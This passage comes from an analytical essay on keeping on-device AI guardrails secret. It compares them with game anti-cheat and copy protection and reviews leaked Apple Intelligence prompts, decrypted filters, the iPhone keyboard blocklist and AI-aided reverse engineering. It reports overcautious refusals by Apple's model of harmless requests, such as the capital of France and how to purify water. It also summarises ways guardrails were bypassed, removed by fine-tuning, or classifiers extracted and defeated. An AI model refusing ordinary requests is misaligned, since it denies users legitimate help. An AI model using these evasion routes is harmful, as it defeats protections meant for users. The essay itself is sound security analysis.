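The server can prevent or detect some cheating without relying on the player's computer. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, advises developers to let the server decide what happens in a game and to send a player's position to others only when necessary. A cheat can't reveal an opponent whose position never reached the cheater's computer. The server can also check for suspicious play. *Identify As A Human Does* (2024) explains that cheaters have to outperform other people to win, however well they hide their software,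 and that the server records what they do.

But cheats now imitate human aiming, which makes them harder to recognize from play alone. Strict checking on the server also adds work and delay, according to *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025), and players of fast games notice even small delays. Many companies therefore still leave some of the checking to the player's computer.

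### Code that changes after installation

*Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (Abrath, Coppens and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to change protected software while people are using it. The vendor removes some pieces of the program before shipping it, and the program downloads them from a server when it needs them. The server can later make the program discard those pieces and fetch different versions. Someone who studies the installed file will therefore find parts missing, and the pieces they find in a running copy may soon be replaced.

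The researchers prefer to keep the schedule for these changes on the server, because an attacker could learn or tamper with a schedule stored in the program. Their method works only for software that is always online. That is a reasonable requirement for a multiplayer game, but one of the main reasons to run AI on a phone is to use it offline.

One anti-cheat system gives players different copies of the same game. Collins, Muench and Chothia (2025), in *Watching the Watchers*, explain that all players start with the same version, then receive a patch when they first run it and more patches at fairly regular intervals. The patches move important values to new places in memory, change how the game encrypts them and rearrange the code. A cheat maker must then either adapt the cheat to each copy or write a more general one, which is difficult and slow.

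This undermines the "break once" approach that defeated film protection, because what someone learns from one copy is of limited use on another. It works because a game plays the same wherever in memory it stores a value such as the player's health.

### Why some bans arrive late

Valve's system, Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC), flags an account as soon as it detects a cheat. The player usually finds out a few days to a week later, according to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*. The delay lets Valve catch more users of the same cheat before its maker can warn them. It also conceals what the software detected, a reason Collins and colleagues give for delays in some games.

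Suppose a cheat maker needs ten tests to work out what the software detects, and has to see the result of each before designing the next. The waiting adds up to at most ten minutes if the game reacts within a minute, but to ten weeks if each ban takes a week, and the company may have changed the rule by then. Trying several things in the same week saves time, but if Valve then bans the account, the cheat maker can't tell which one caused the ban. Varying the delay also helps the company, because a fixed delay would let the cheat maker count back to the day of the detection.

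Cheat makers can use extra accounts to run more tests, so game companies try to make new accounts harder to get. Overwatch 2 requires a new phone number for each account, and a hardware ban may force a cheat maker to replace or disguise parts of a computer.

Delaying penalties hurts honest players, because the cheater can keep playing against them. In Counter-Strike 2, a newer part of Valve's anti-cheat system cancels the match when it detects a cheater. This protects the other players, but the cheater learns immediately that they were detected.

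Most safety rules on a phone can't use delayed penalties. Blurring a nude photo, for example, only helps if it happens before a child opens the photo. Apple's abandoned photo-matching system could hide its results because the phone didn't have to act on them. A messaging company could wait before suspending a spammer's account, but in the meantime it would have to either deliver the spam or block it and risk the spammer noticing.

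### Secrecy for a limited time

If a company replaces a rule regularly, it doesn't need to keep any one version secret forever. Let L be the number of days between a rule's release and the day an outsider reads it, and let T be the number of days between replacements. The share of its life for which the rule stays secret is then

min(1, L/T)

The minimum is there because a rule can't be secret for more than its whole life.

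If outsiders need 10 days to read a hypothetical phishing filter's rules and the vendor replaces the rules every 40 days, each version is secret for 25% of its life. Replacing the rules every 20 days raises that share to 50%, and replacing them every 10 days raises it to 100%. Replacing them every 5 days would leave a margin in case outsiders got faster.

Halving T has the same effect as doubling L until the share reaches 100%. Obfuscation therefore looks better here than it did for films. Obfuscation that confuses people for ten days is enough for a rule that the vendor will throw away in ten days, but it hardly helps a rule that has to last for years.

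The model holds only if each replacement makes the attacker's old knowledge useless. If most of the attacker's work carries over, reading the second version might take one day instead of ten, and on a 20-day schedule that version would be secret only 5% of the time. Devices also have to receive the replacement promptly. Suppose an attacker starts work on the day of release and needs ten days, but a phone installs each version four days late. On a 20-day schedule, that phone runs a secret rule for only 6 days, or 30% of the time.

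Vendors also can't observe L directly, since someone who reads a rule may keep quiet about it, but Valve has published one figure that gives a rough idea. In February 2014 its chief executive, Gabe Newell, explained a test that had led Valve to ban 570 players. Tom's Hardware's *Valve Says Its Anti-cheat System Doesn't Spy on Users* reports that the test worked for 13 days before cheat makers found a way around it. If L was 13 days, replacing such tests every two weeks would have kept them secret 93% of the time, and replacing them every 90 days only 14%. The true L may have been shorter, because cheat makers had to understand the test before they could defeat it.

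Newell said Valve's goal was to make cheats cost more than their makers could expect to earn from them. Abrath and colleagues similarly count a protection as successful if it delays attackers long enough for the vendor to make a healthy profit, so a company can succeed even if attackers eventually break every protection it releases.

### What stronger protection does to the price of cheats

Collins and colleagues tested whether anti-cheat software raises attackers' costs. They found 80 websites selling cheats for about $10 to $240 a month. They estimated from the sites' traffic that 30,000 to 174,000 people bought cheats each month, spending a total of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. They then ran 14 experiments on each of the 11 games to see which kinds of tampering the software prevented or punished, and ranked the games by the results.

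Cheats cost more for games with stronger protection. The correlation between a game's rank for protection and the average price of its cheats was 0.948, where 1 is perfect. A game's popularity was almost unrelated to the price. For 37 days, the researchers also recorded whether sellers at nine sites listed their cheats as working. Cheats for Valorant, which ranked first, were listed as working 50% of the time on average, compared with 98% for Battlefield 1, which ranked last and had hardly any protection on the player's computer.

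Half of the cheats the researchers were monitoring for the shooter The Finals went down within a day of a small update to the game. After another update a few days later, five cheats went offline for two to seven days and then came back. A company that relied on such updates alone would have to issue one about every two days to keep all five offline.

This is good evidence that protection raises costs, but weaker evidence about secrecy. The ranking covers many defences at once, including kernel drivers and hardware bans, and nobody has measured the effect of frequent changes alone. Eleven games are also a small sample, and the uptime figures come from sellers, who have a reason to exaggerate. For nearly every game, at least one cheat worked throughout the 37 days, so customers willing to shop around could usually cheat whenever they wanted.

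### The value of twelve weeks

Research on copy protection for games has directly estimated the value of a delay. Many publishers use Denuvo, which is difficult to remove but is usually cracked eventually. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. According to App2Top, he estimated that a game loses about 20% of its total revenue if it is cracked in its first week, 5% if the protection lasts six weeks, and almost nothing if it lasts twelve.

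Companies don't publish sales figures for individual games, so Volckmann used new Steam reviews and player counts instead, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. The percentages are therefore less exact than they look. But he found that neither a game's price nor its ratings explained how soon somebody cracked it, heise's *Games* reports. The games cracked early therefore don't seem to have been different from the start, which makes the comparison more convincing. Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, especially as many players dislike it.

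Those three months have become harder to get. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that in September 2026 hackers cracked six Denuvo games in about a day. Several of these were years old, so by Volckmann's estimates their publishers lost little. It also mentions one new game that stayed uncracked for only a month and another that hackers cracked almost as soon as it appeared. Denuvo has since sued a hacker over cracks for 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

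Most of a safety rule's value comes after the first twelve weeks. For example, a child's phone needs to blur unwanted pictures as much in its third year as in its first week. A publisher can protect a game once and then stop, but the vendor of a safety rule would have to keep replacing it for as long as people used the product.

### What players put up with

Players have to give game companies a great deal of access to their computers. Valorant's anti-cheat software runs even when no one is playing, and many people objected on security and privacy grounds when Riot introduced it. Collins and colleagues found that it also suppresses a Windows feature that protects the kernel, to set traps for cheats. They still think anti-cheat systems include some of the best software defences in use. *TPM-Attest* cites a less favourable audit, in which two of four kernel-level systems behaved like rootkits,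 malicious programs that hide deep inside an operating system.

Secrecy makes it harder for players to judge whether this access is reasonable. The test that Newell described became public because a Reddit user accused Valve of collecting records of the websites its players visited. Newell replied that the software had looked only for servers that cheat sellers use to check whether their customers have paid, and had sent Valve only hashes of the matches. He conceded that VAC was a "scary looking piece of software", and said that damaging people's trust in it might be cheaper for cheat makers than writing better cheats. Techdirt's *Valve* (2014) praised the reply, but one reader complained in the comments that Newell was lumping critics together with cheaters. Newell left it to players to decide whether Valve was trustworthy, and most of them had little other basis for judging the software.

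Wrongful bans are a more tangible harm. Steam Support's *I've been VAC banned* tells players that they can't appeal and that Valve won't say which program it detected, because this "would only benefit cheat developers". Valve removes a ban if its own investigation finds a mistake. It reversed more than 12,000 bans in one Call of Duty game after an ordinary update to the game's files set off the detector. Another Steam Support page, *Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) System*, says that updated graphics drivers won't trigger a ban, but in 2023 a new feature in AMD's drivers triggered bans. Players could have pointed to the driver at once if they had known what Valve had detected.

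Frequent changes create more opportunities for such mistakes. On 18 November 2026, an update to Apex Legends wrongly banned about 1,000 players, according to Kicevski (2026), in *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error*. The game's developer, Respawn, then switched off the faulty detection and reversed the bans. If one change in a hundred caused a serious failure, a company that changed its rules weekly would have one about every two years, while a company that changed them daily would have three or four a year.

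Some players also get their bans reviewed faster than others. In September 2026 the Call of Duty team admitted that it had wrongly banned a professional player during a public test of a new game, and blamed an overlap between separate detections. It had quickly reversed the ban after his team complained publicly. Parreno (2026), in *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player Ban*, asked whether someone without an audience would have been treated the same way. *Call Of Duty Anti-Cheat Boss Explains Ban Reviews* (GamerHeadlines, 2026) reports that the game's security chief, David Andrews, later explained how the company reviews automated bans. An internal review can catch mistakes, but it doesn't let the player respond to the evidence.

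### Which safety rules can change this often

Rules against phishing and spam are the best candidates for frequent changes. Scammers keep changing their sites and messages, so the vendor has to update its rules anyway, and someone who reads last month's rules may learn mostly about last month's scams. Apple's overrides list could work similarly, since engineers can drop an entry once a new model version fixes the problem behind it.

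A vendor that replaces its rules this way could also publish the old ones for auditors. Newell could explain Valve's test freely because it no longer worked. If publishing a retired rule would still help attackers, the new rule is probably too similar to the old one, and replacing it gives the vendor less secrecy than it thinks.

Classifiers are harder to replace in this sense. A vendor can retrain a nudity classifier to make somewhat different mistakes, so an altered picture that got past the old version may not get past the new one. But both versions have to recognize nudity, and they probably learn from many of the same examples, so some weaknesses are likely to survive. How much an attacker's knowledge still helps after retraining would have to be measured for each classifier.

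A stable ban on a category of content can't change in this way. A vendor can encrypt its list of slurs with a new key every morning and store it in a different place on every phone, but the words stay the same. Once somebody has read the list, L is effectively zero for every later version, however often the vendor releases one.

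## What has become public about the guardrails of on-device AI

The rules that ship with on-device AI started becoming public before most people could use the products. Apple gave developers the first test versions of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, on 29 July 2024. Within about a week, a Reddit user had found what looked like Apple's instructions to its language model in files on a Mac. Outsiders have since read or bypassed other rules from Apple and Google. How much this harms a vendor depends partly on which checks it runs on the device and which on a server.

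### Which checks run where

In June 2026 Apple announced its current family of models, which it built with Google. Two run on the device. The smaller has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The larger has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, and it needs Apple's most capable chips. Three more models run on Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple says never stores users' data or shares it with anyone, including Apple.

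Other companies' apps can use the on-device model through a framework that applies guardrails automatically. In its 2025 talk, Apple told developers that the input these guardrails check includes the developers' own instructions and the model's calls to other software, as well as the user's words.

Apple also expects developers to add their own rules. In the talk, the speaker suggested that the maker of a trivia game could keep a list of forbidden keywords or train a classifier to avoid controversial topics. The speaker compared these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a problem gets through only if the holes line up. If the app works offline, all the layers are on the user's phone, and the secrecy of the developer's layers depends on how well the developer protects them.

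Developers can now reach server models through the same framework. Apple's *WWDC26 Highlights* (2026) lists one session on using Apple's model on Private Cloud Compute and another on bringing in other companies' models. Anthropic, which offers its model Claude this way, says in an announcement quoted by Tsai (2026) that requests go directly from the app to Anthropic's servers and that Apple sees neither the prompts nor the responses. Apple's servers therefore can't check them. An app could apply Apple's rules when the phone is offline and Anthropic's when it is online, and a user might not know whose rules caused a refusal.

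Google runs SafetyCore's nudity classifier and the filters around Gemini Nano on the phone. Microsoft's content moderation for Windows also runs locally and uses a published severity scale.

Apple publishes more about how it makes its rules than about what they contain. Its 2025 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes how Apple consulted legal, language and cultural experts and looked at its decisions for earlier products. But the report names only three areas from a taxonomy of 6 categories and 58 subcategories, and gives no figures for how often the guardrails miss harmful content or block harmless content. Learn Prompting's *Apple's Ethical AI* describes a different version, with 12 categories and 51 subcategories. Without the full lists, an outsider can't tell whether Apple covered new harms or just rearranged the old ones.

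### Plain English in a test version

The files from August 2024 were easy to understand because Apple had written its instructions in ordinary sentences. The programmer Willison (2024) reproduced one of them in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*. It seemed to be part of a safety filter for generating images, and in it Apple told the model to sort each request as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, to name the categories it violated. The twelve categories included drugs, gore, self-harm and weapons, as well as vaguer ones such as "toxic".

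The instruction listed the categories without defining them. A reader couldn't tell whether a request for a picture of a cannon outside a museum would count as "weapons", because that depended on what the model had learned in training. Willison added that Apple might be combining the instructions with adapters, small additions to a model that tune it for one task, in which case the text was only part of the rule.

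It also wasn't certain that the rule was in use. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* noted that the files might be left over from development, but considered it fair to assume they were real. AppleInsider's *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster* gives some support for that assumption. The site had obtained several of Apple's instructions from people familiar with the project before Apple announced the product in June, and then found them in the test version. The files were therefore probably genuine, although Apple could still have changed them before the public release. Because some of the instructions leaked before Apple put them on any customer's device, encrypting the files would not have kept those instructions secret.

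People had read the rules, but none of these three accounts describes anyone getting around them. Willison expected the image filter to be easy to trick, and AppleInsider thought users might find workarounds, but both based their predictions on the text and neither reported a test. None of the accounts includes a response from Apple.

Apple had told the model behind Memories, a feature of the Photos app, to avoid content that was religious, political, violent or sexual, or "in any way negative, sad or provocative". This was the most revealing instruction about quality, and it had little to do with attackers. Read literally, it would rule out memories of a christening or a funeral. A reader of AppleInsider asked what would happen if all their best memories were like that. Someone who only used the feature would have had trouble noticing the rule, since they would see only the memories it produced.

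### The decrypted files of 2025

In mid-2025 somebody decrypted a set of Apple's safety files and published the contents. Readers' reactions are known mostly from online discussions such as *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a short thread on the forum Tildes. Participants suggested that critics could use the files to look for false positives or for insults Apple had missed, that other developers could copy the rules, and that people with illegal material might try to disguise it. Nobody in the thread reported having defeated a filter, and Apple is not known to have responded publicly.

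One participant compared the American and Danish filters for suggested email replies. The American list blocked phrases such as "white people" and "illegal immigrant", and the Danish list blocked the same phrases in Danish. The participant had expected the Danish list to include words that matter more in Danish arguments about race, such as "migrant", and concluded that Apple mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity in the United States.

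One comparison by one reader, who found the files hard to follow, is not enough to support that conclusion. Danish was not among the languages in the evaluations Apple published in its 2025 report, so the list may have been an early version that native speakers had yet to revise. But the observation fits what Citizen Lab had found in Apple's engraving filter, where some of mainland China's political rules had spread to Hong Kong. In both cases Apple seems to have started with one region's list and applied it in another.

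### What developers found without reading anything

App developers were finding other faults at about the same time, just by using the model. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer trying to summarize news found that the guardrails rejected any article about somebody's death. Another was building a camping assistant and got errors on more than half of the prompts, including questions about purifying water. A third asked for the capital of France and was refused. The same question failed for several other real countries, but the model answered it for the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The developer guessed that country names were triggering a rule about politics. The next test version answered the questions about real countries.

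An Apple employee apologized in the thread, said the company was working to reduce false positives, and asked developers to report their language and region because these affect the guardrails. For tasks such as summarizing news, the employee recommended an official setting that turns the guardrails off, but warned that the model might still refuse. Apple's model therefore seems to have learned some refusals in training, separately from the guardrails, so someone who had read every guardrail still wouldn't know everything the product would refuse.

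A developer on iOS 27 still reported frequent errors when asking the model on Private Cloud Compute to analyse harmless songs, and identical requests didn't always get the same result. This inconsistency makes a filter harder to study from its answers. If a guardrail blocks a certain request 20% of the time, a person who tries it five times has about a one-in-three chance of never seeing it blocked.

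The developers in the thread could only guess what caused the errors, and one asked Apple to at least include the reason in the error message. The decrypted files, by contrast, showed which phrases Apple had listed, but not how often those phrases interfered with ordinary requests.

### SafetyCore and the 2026 test of Apple's safeguards

In September 2025 researchers at Skyld AI, a company that sells protection for AI models, reported that they had extracted SafetyCore's classifier and defeated it. This doesn't prove that they had to extract it first, because anyone with an Android phone can test altered pictures on the classifier. Having a copy probably helped, though, as it did with Chrome's phishing filter. Google has made no known public response. Skyld has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of extraction, but that doesn't make the result wrong.

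Phone owners have little reason to defeat this classifier because an adult can usually choose to view a blurred picture. The people who would benefit are senders of unwanted nude pictures, who would have to alter a picture in advance. Most of them probably won't go to that trouble unless somebody turns the method into a simple program.

In April 2026 researchers from the RSAC security conference reported that they had got past Apple's local safeguards with 76 of 100 random prompts, according to heise's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence*. The margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, but even the low end would be a poor result for Apple. The news coverage doesn't make clear whether the researchers had read any of the safety rules. They may not have needed to, because any app developer can send prompts to the local model for free.

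This time Apple did respond. The researchers had told it about the problem the previous October, and it has since changed its operating systems and its Private Cloud Compute servers, according to heise. Apple Intelligence does most of its work on the device and sends more complex requests to those servers, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack*. If the servers needed changes too, the weakness probably didn't come only from putting the rules where users could study them. The 76% applies to the safeguards as the researchers tested them, and Apple's changes may have lowered it.

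### The keyboard's grey list

The best-documented disclosure came in November 2026 and concerned a much simpler feature, the iPhone's keyboard, which suggests the next word as people type and lets them enter a word by swiping a finger across its letters. In 2024 Willison described an analysis by Jack Cook, who found that the suggestions came from a language model with 34 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of Apple's smaller on-device model.

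In September an independent researcher, Derik Kauffman, noticed that swipe typing on Apple's keyboard worked for "black man" but had trouble with "white man". He used AI coding tools to look for the reason and found a hidden list of phrases in the operating system. The Jerusalem Post's *Apple's predictive text restrictions include political terms*, a Reuters story, gives his conservative estimate of the total as about 100,000 words and phrases across all languages, not counting Chinese characters. The English list has 4,513 entries, many of which also cover related forms of the same words. According to *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing* (2026), Apple has similar lists for 27 other languages and scripts.

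This list was plainly in use, unlike the files from 2024. When Reuters tried a small sample of the phrases on an iPhone, all of them were hard to swipe or missing from the suggestions. Matt Suiche, a security engineer, independently recovered a nearly identical list, which he said had been there for years. Kauffman had come to suspect that a rule existed just by using the keyboard normally, but he could hardly have found thousands of entries by swiping phrases one at a time.

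Apple uses the list to keep its own software from suggesting something offensive, and that works just as well now that the list is public. The list doesn't stop anyone from writing anything, so nobody needed to defeat it. People can type every phrase letter by letter, and the keyboard often accepts a slightly different wording. It is hard to see what an attacker gained from the disclosure, but Apple now faced many questions about individual entries, which it had previously avoided.

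Most of the entries are vulgar or offensive phrases, or phrases about drugs, sex or violence. Kauffman thought it reasonable to keep people from sending such things by accident. But his website, Swipeblocked, also shows many entries that look like mistakes. The list includes "Taiwan is country" but not "Taiwan is a country". It blocks "illegal immunization" along with "illegal immigration", perhaps because a person or program mistook one for a form of the other. It also blocks "read gay smut" but not "read smut". Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whose killing in Florida in 2012 led to national protests, is the only person whose full name is on the list. Another entry, "iMessage isn't working", seems to protect only Apple.

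The lists differ by language, and Apple, or a supplier, had adapted them to local politics. The Hindi list covers insults to both Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his main opponent, Rahul Gandhi. French speakers can't swipe the French for "immigration too high", and Hebrew speakers can't swipe "occupied territories". Meduza's *Apple blocked swipe-typing for 100,000 words and phrases* (2026) found Russian phrases about Putin and about deploying troops. These lists suit their users better than the Danish email filter seemed to, but adapting them also involves the vendor in local disputes. For example, someone had to decide that "occupied territories", a phrase many Israelis and Palestinians use to describe where people live, was too sensitive to suggest.

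When Reuters tried to swipe "United Ireland" on Apple's keyboard, the phone often wrote "United Iceland". Apple told Reuters that it set up the keyboard to avoid suggestions that might be inappropriate or offensive, and that users could always type what they wanted. It didn't comment on the size of the list or explain the political entries. As of 15 November, its support page described no setting to turn the list off.

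## How on-device AI changes the threat model

If Apple had kept its keyboard list on a server, Derik Kauffman could still have noticed that some phrases were hard to swipe, but he couldn't have read the whole list. But the keyboard would have had to send Apple what people were typing, and its suggestions would have stopped working offline.

A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. Moving a guardrail from a server to a device mainly changes what attackers can do.

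| | Guardrail on a server | Same guardrail on a device |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | The vendor's staff, and anyone who breaks in or receives a leak | Anyone who can extract it from a copy of the product |
| Who can test it without limit | Nobody, if the vendor counts and restricts queries | Anyone with a copy |
| Who can alter it | The vendor's staff, or an intruder | An owner or malware with full control of the device |
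| Who can log misuse | The vendor, across all accounts | Nobody but the owner, unless the device reports it |
| How fast a fix arrives | With the next request | When the device installs an update, which may be never |

A server can suspend an account after ten suspicious requests, but a phone's owner can keep trying to get past safeguards that run on the phone. The extra attempts can matter a lot. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could get past AI safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and some safeguards may hold however often people try.

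*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists lost oversight and incomplete repairs among the many risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote the framework together. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see how people use the model, notice patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. It also can't repair the model for everyone at once, as a company that hosts a model can, because a repair helps only where other developers choose to install it.

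Apple's on-device models fall somewhere between server-hosted and open-weight models. Apple can send updates to every supported iPhone, which the publisher of an open-weight model can't do, but it sees about as little of how people use its models. A vendor of either kind can move a rule from its server to its customers' devices, but moving the rule back won't retrieve the copies people have kept.

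The guardrail may also become less effective when it moves onto the device. A common design uses a second model to check the first, which roughly doubles the computation, and many phones don't have the memory for it. Vendors often compress models to fit, and *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) cites research showing that compression can introduce or worsen safety weaknesses.

### Sentences anyone can read, and mistakes nobody has seen

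A parent or a journalist can understand a published plain-language instruction as well as an engineer can, whereas a DVD key meant nothing to most people who came across it.

Readable rules are useful to the people who maintain them. Zhou and colleagues built a safety system for small language models that keeps its moderation rules and thresholds in a configuration outside the model, so operators can revise them without retraining. The system also records each decision and the policy behind it. This design suits a company that runs the system on its own machines, but a vendor that shipped the same configuration to millions of phones would give every customer a readable summary of its policy.

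A vendor can replace a written instruction with a soft prompt, a short series of trained numbers that the software puts in front of the user's request. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) does this to save memory. The method added less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to computation. Nobody can read a soft prompt as a sentence, so it probably hides the vendor's wording quite well, but people can still see what the model refuses.

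Classifiers are also hard to read, but they can expose mistakes that their own developers have never seen, whereas a word list contains only what its developers put there. In 2021, Abelson and colleagues reviewed research going back to 2013 and concluded that someone with access to a model can alter virtually any content so that the model fails to detect it. Researchers had broken most of the proposed defences or found that they made the model perform considerably worse. An attacker can search for these failures offline, so the vendor gets no warning. The later results on SafetyCore are consistent with the review.

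More informative classifiers can make on-device safety rules harder to keep secret. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces a guard model that gives better-calibrated scores and can indicate which parts of a text are harmful. These details could make refusals easier to explain, but the paper warns that people could also use them to probe a moderation system and work around it. A server can calculate a detailed score and send back only the word "blocked", but a score calculated on a phone is in the phone's memory even if the app doesn't display it.

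### Removing a rule without reading it

An attacker who can remove a rule doesn't need to know its contents. Abelson and colleagues point out that if the rule is part of a single app, avoiding it may be as simple as switching to another app.

Someone who controls a language model can also change the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new examples. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to govern AI models in use and found that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, though controls on an outside platform can survive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the safeguards of open-weight models as relatively easy to remove. According to Tse and colleagues, even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safety training, so people can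 do this by accident.

Once a user can replace the vendor's files, the safety rule's integrity has failed and keeping the rule confidential protects very little. Confidentiality might still spare the vendor some embarrassment or keep a competitor from copying the rule. It is worth more on a locked phone, where the owner can't easily replace the vendor's signed files and studying the rule may be the easiest way around it.

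Some attackers won't bother with the phone's rules. A person who wants an AI model to write threats can download one whose safeguards somebody else has already removed. Once one person has done this and shared the model, anyone can download it. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and considerable expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. But smaller models run on a single graphics card and may still be good substitutes for the model on a phone.

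The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By the same measure, publishing the guardrails on a phone's writing assistant probably adds little risk, because people who want harmful text can get it elsewhere. That reasoning doesn't apply to spam filters, because a spammer has to get past the filter on someone else's phone, and having an unrestricted model doesn't help with that.

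### Rules that protect the user and rules that restrain the user

Phishing warnings and filters that blur pictures from strangers protect the phone's user, who usually wants them to work. The attacker is the sender, who can't switch off the filter on the recipient's phone, so the rules are fairly safe from tampering. The sender may also get only one chance before the recipient blocks them, and secrecy helps by making that attempt harder to prepare. But the sender can buy the same phone and practise on it, so secrecy helps most if the vendor can limit what a buyer learns, for example with trusted hardware or frequent changes to the rules.

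AI agents that operate a phone for its owner, by reading the screen and tapping buttons, need protective rules too. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) trains a small guardrail that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The guardrail can step in as soon as the agent's actions no longer follow from the user's instructions, even if the agent hasn't yet done anything harmful. The owner has good reason to leave it on. An attacker might instead be someone who has written a message or web page that the agent will read.

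Other rules restrain the user, such as a refusal to write an insult or a lock on a child's camera. The attacker is then the person holding the device. An adult who owns the phone can often use another app or model, so secrecy adds little. A parent's passcode may prevent a child from removing the rule or installing an alternative. The child can still test the rule as often as they like, and teenagers can share what they find. Secrecy might delay this, but the passcode is probably the stronger protection.

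The same classifier can protect a user or restrain one. Apple's Communication Safety protects a child when it blurs a picture the child didn't want, but it restrains a child under 13 who wants to see the picture and needs a parent's passcode. The British government's plan to stop children from taking nude images would use a similar classifier mostly as a restraint.

The restraint is more serious when a device reports to other people. Abelson and colleagues warn that a system that tells parents about nude images could reveal that a child is gay before the child has chosen to tell them. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), which is more favourable to client-side scanning, calls it a legitimate concern that a device might act for a third party and incriminate its user. It argues that society should weigh this concern against the benefits to all users, and adds that devices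 already analyse people's data for signs of crime.

I think it matters for secrecy whether a rule protects the user or works against them, even when the code is identical. People may reasonably let a company hide a phishing filter from them, since both want it to catch scammers. They have less reason to trust a hidden rule that works against them, and secrecy also tends to achieve least for such rules.

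### AI that reads compiled software

Companies usually ship software as compiled instructions for a processor, without the names and comments that helped its programmers understand it. Reverse engineering means working out what such a program does. Until recently, this took rare skills and a lot of patience, and that difficulty protected many rules that had not been hidden carefully.

AI has quickly changed reverse engineering for hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that decomp.dev, a website where they shared tools and tracked progress, announced its closure on 15 October. Its administrator wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work much faster, though people still had to guide the models and review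 their code. The site was closing because volunteers no longer needed one another, and because some people were using AI to finish other groups' projects without contributing to them.

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues measured how much language models help people analyse smaller programs. They observed 24 novices and 24 experts working on two programs for a total of more than 109 hours. With a model's help, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98%, to the experts' level. The experts gained little, and the models sometimes misled people with invented details.

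Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, then gave the same two programs to nine models working alone. They scored each analysis on seven points and compared the models' scores with those of the ten best human participants. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 points on the first program and 6.0 on the second, compared with 6.7 and 5.5 for the people. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well. These three models took around 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes for one and 47 for the other.

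Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so someone with enough hardware could run it privately. A software vendor therefore can't count on AI companies to refuse requests to analyse its software.

But the two programs were small. Strong models tended to collect code from all over a program and keep it in their working memory, which won't work if the program is too big. The researchers checked 4,000 real programs and found that between 2% and 39%, depending on the type of program, wouldn't fit even in a working memory of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

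Harder tests gave less impressive results. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges. On the difficult ones, the models could map out a program but often failed to understand what it was doing, and more time or money seldom helped. Some models could also recite memorized answers to one set of public challenges. A word list is probably an easier target, since a person who finds it doesn't have to work out an algorithm.

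Obfuscation still seems to help, but simple kinds may not help much. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate short functions into another programming language. GPT-4.1 correctly translated 92.9% of the ordinary functions and 90.0% of the obfuscated ones. But the study used fairly light obfuscation, such as meaningless names and code that never runs, and the models were given source code instead of compiled programs.

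*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested models on compiled programs that combined several kinds of obfuscation. Under severe obfuscation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored about 63% on a measure of how much of a program's meaning it preserved. Both studies used older models, so current ones may do better.

AI probably changes the threat least for the most popular targets. There were always enough experts who wanted to break a film's protection, and only one had to succeed. The threat changes more for rules that nobody had thought worth extracting, like the keyboard list, which Kauffman uncovered with AI coding tools. Suppose one device owner in ten million is willing and able to extract a rule. An app with 100,000 users would then have a 1% chance of having such a user. If AI made these people a hundred times more common, the app would have about one. App developers who add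 their own keyword lists to Apple's guardrails can therefore no longer rely much on their apps being too obscure for anyone to study.

The same tools help auditors, who often have less money than criminals. They also make each new version of a rule faster to read, so a vendor that relies on frequent changes may have to change its rules even more often.

### How much harm a small model can do

This may seem to matter less because phone models are small. A model that can't explain how to carry out a serious cyberattack doesn't need a secret rule against explaining it. The comparison by Doria and colleagues partly supports this view. Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, scored 0 out of 7 on the first program and 2.4 on the second, far below GPT-5.5 Pro.

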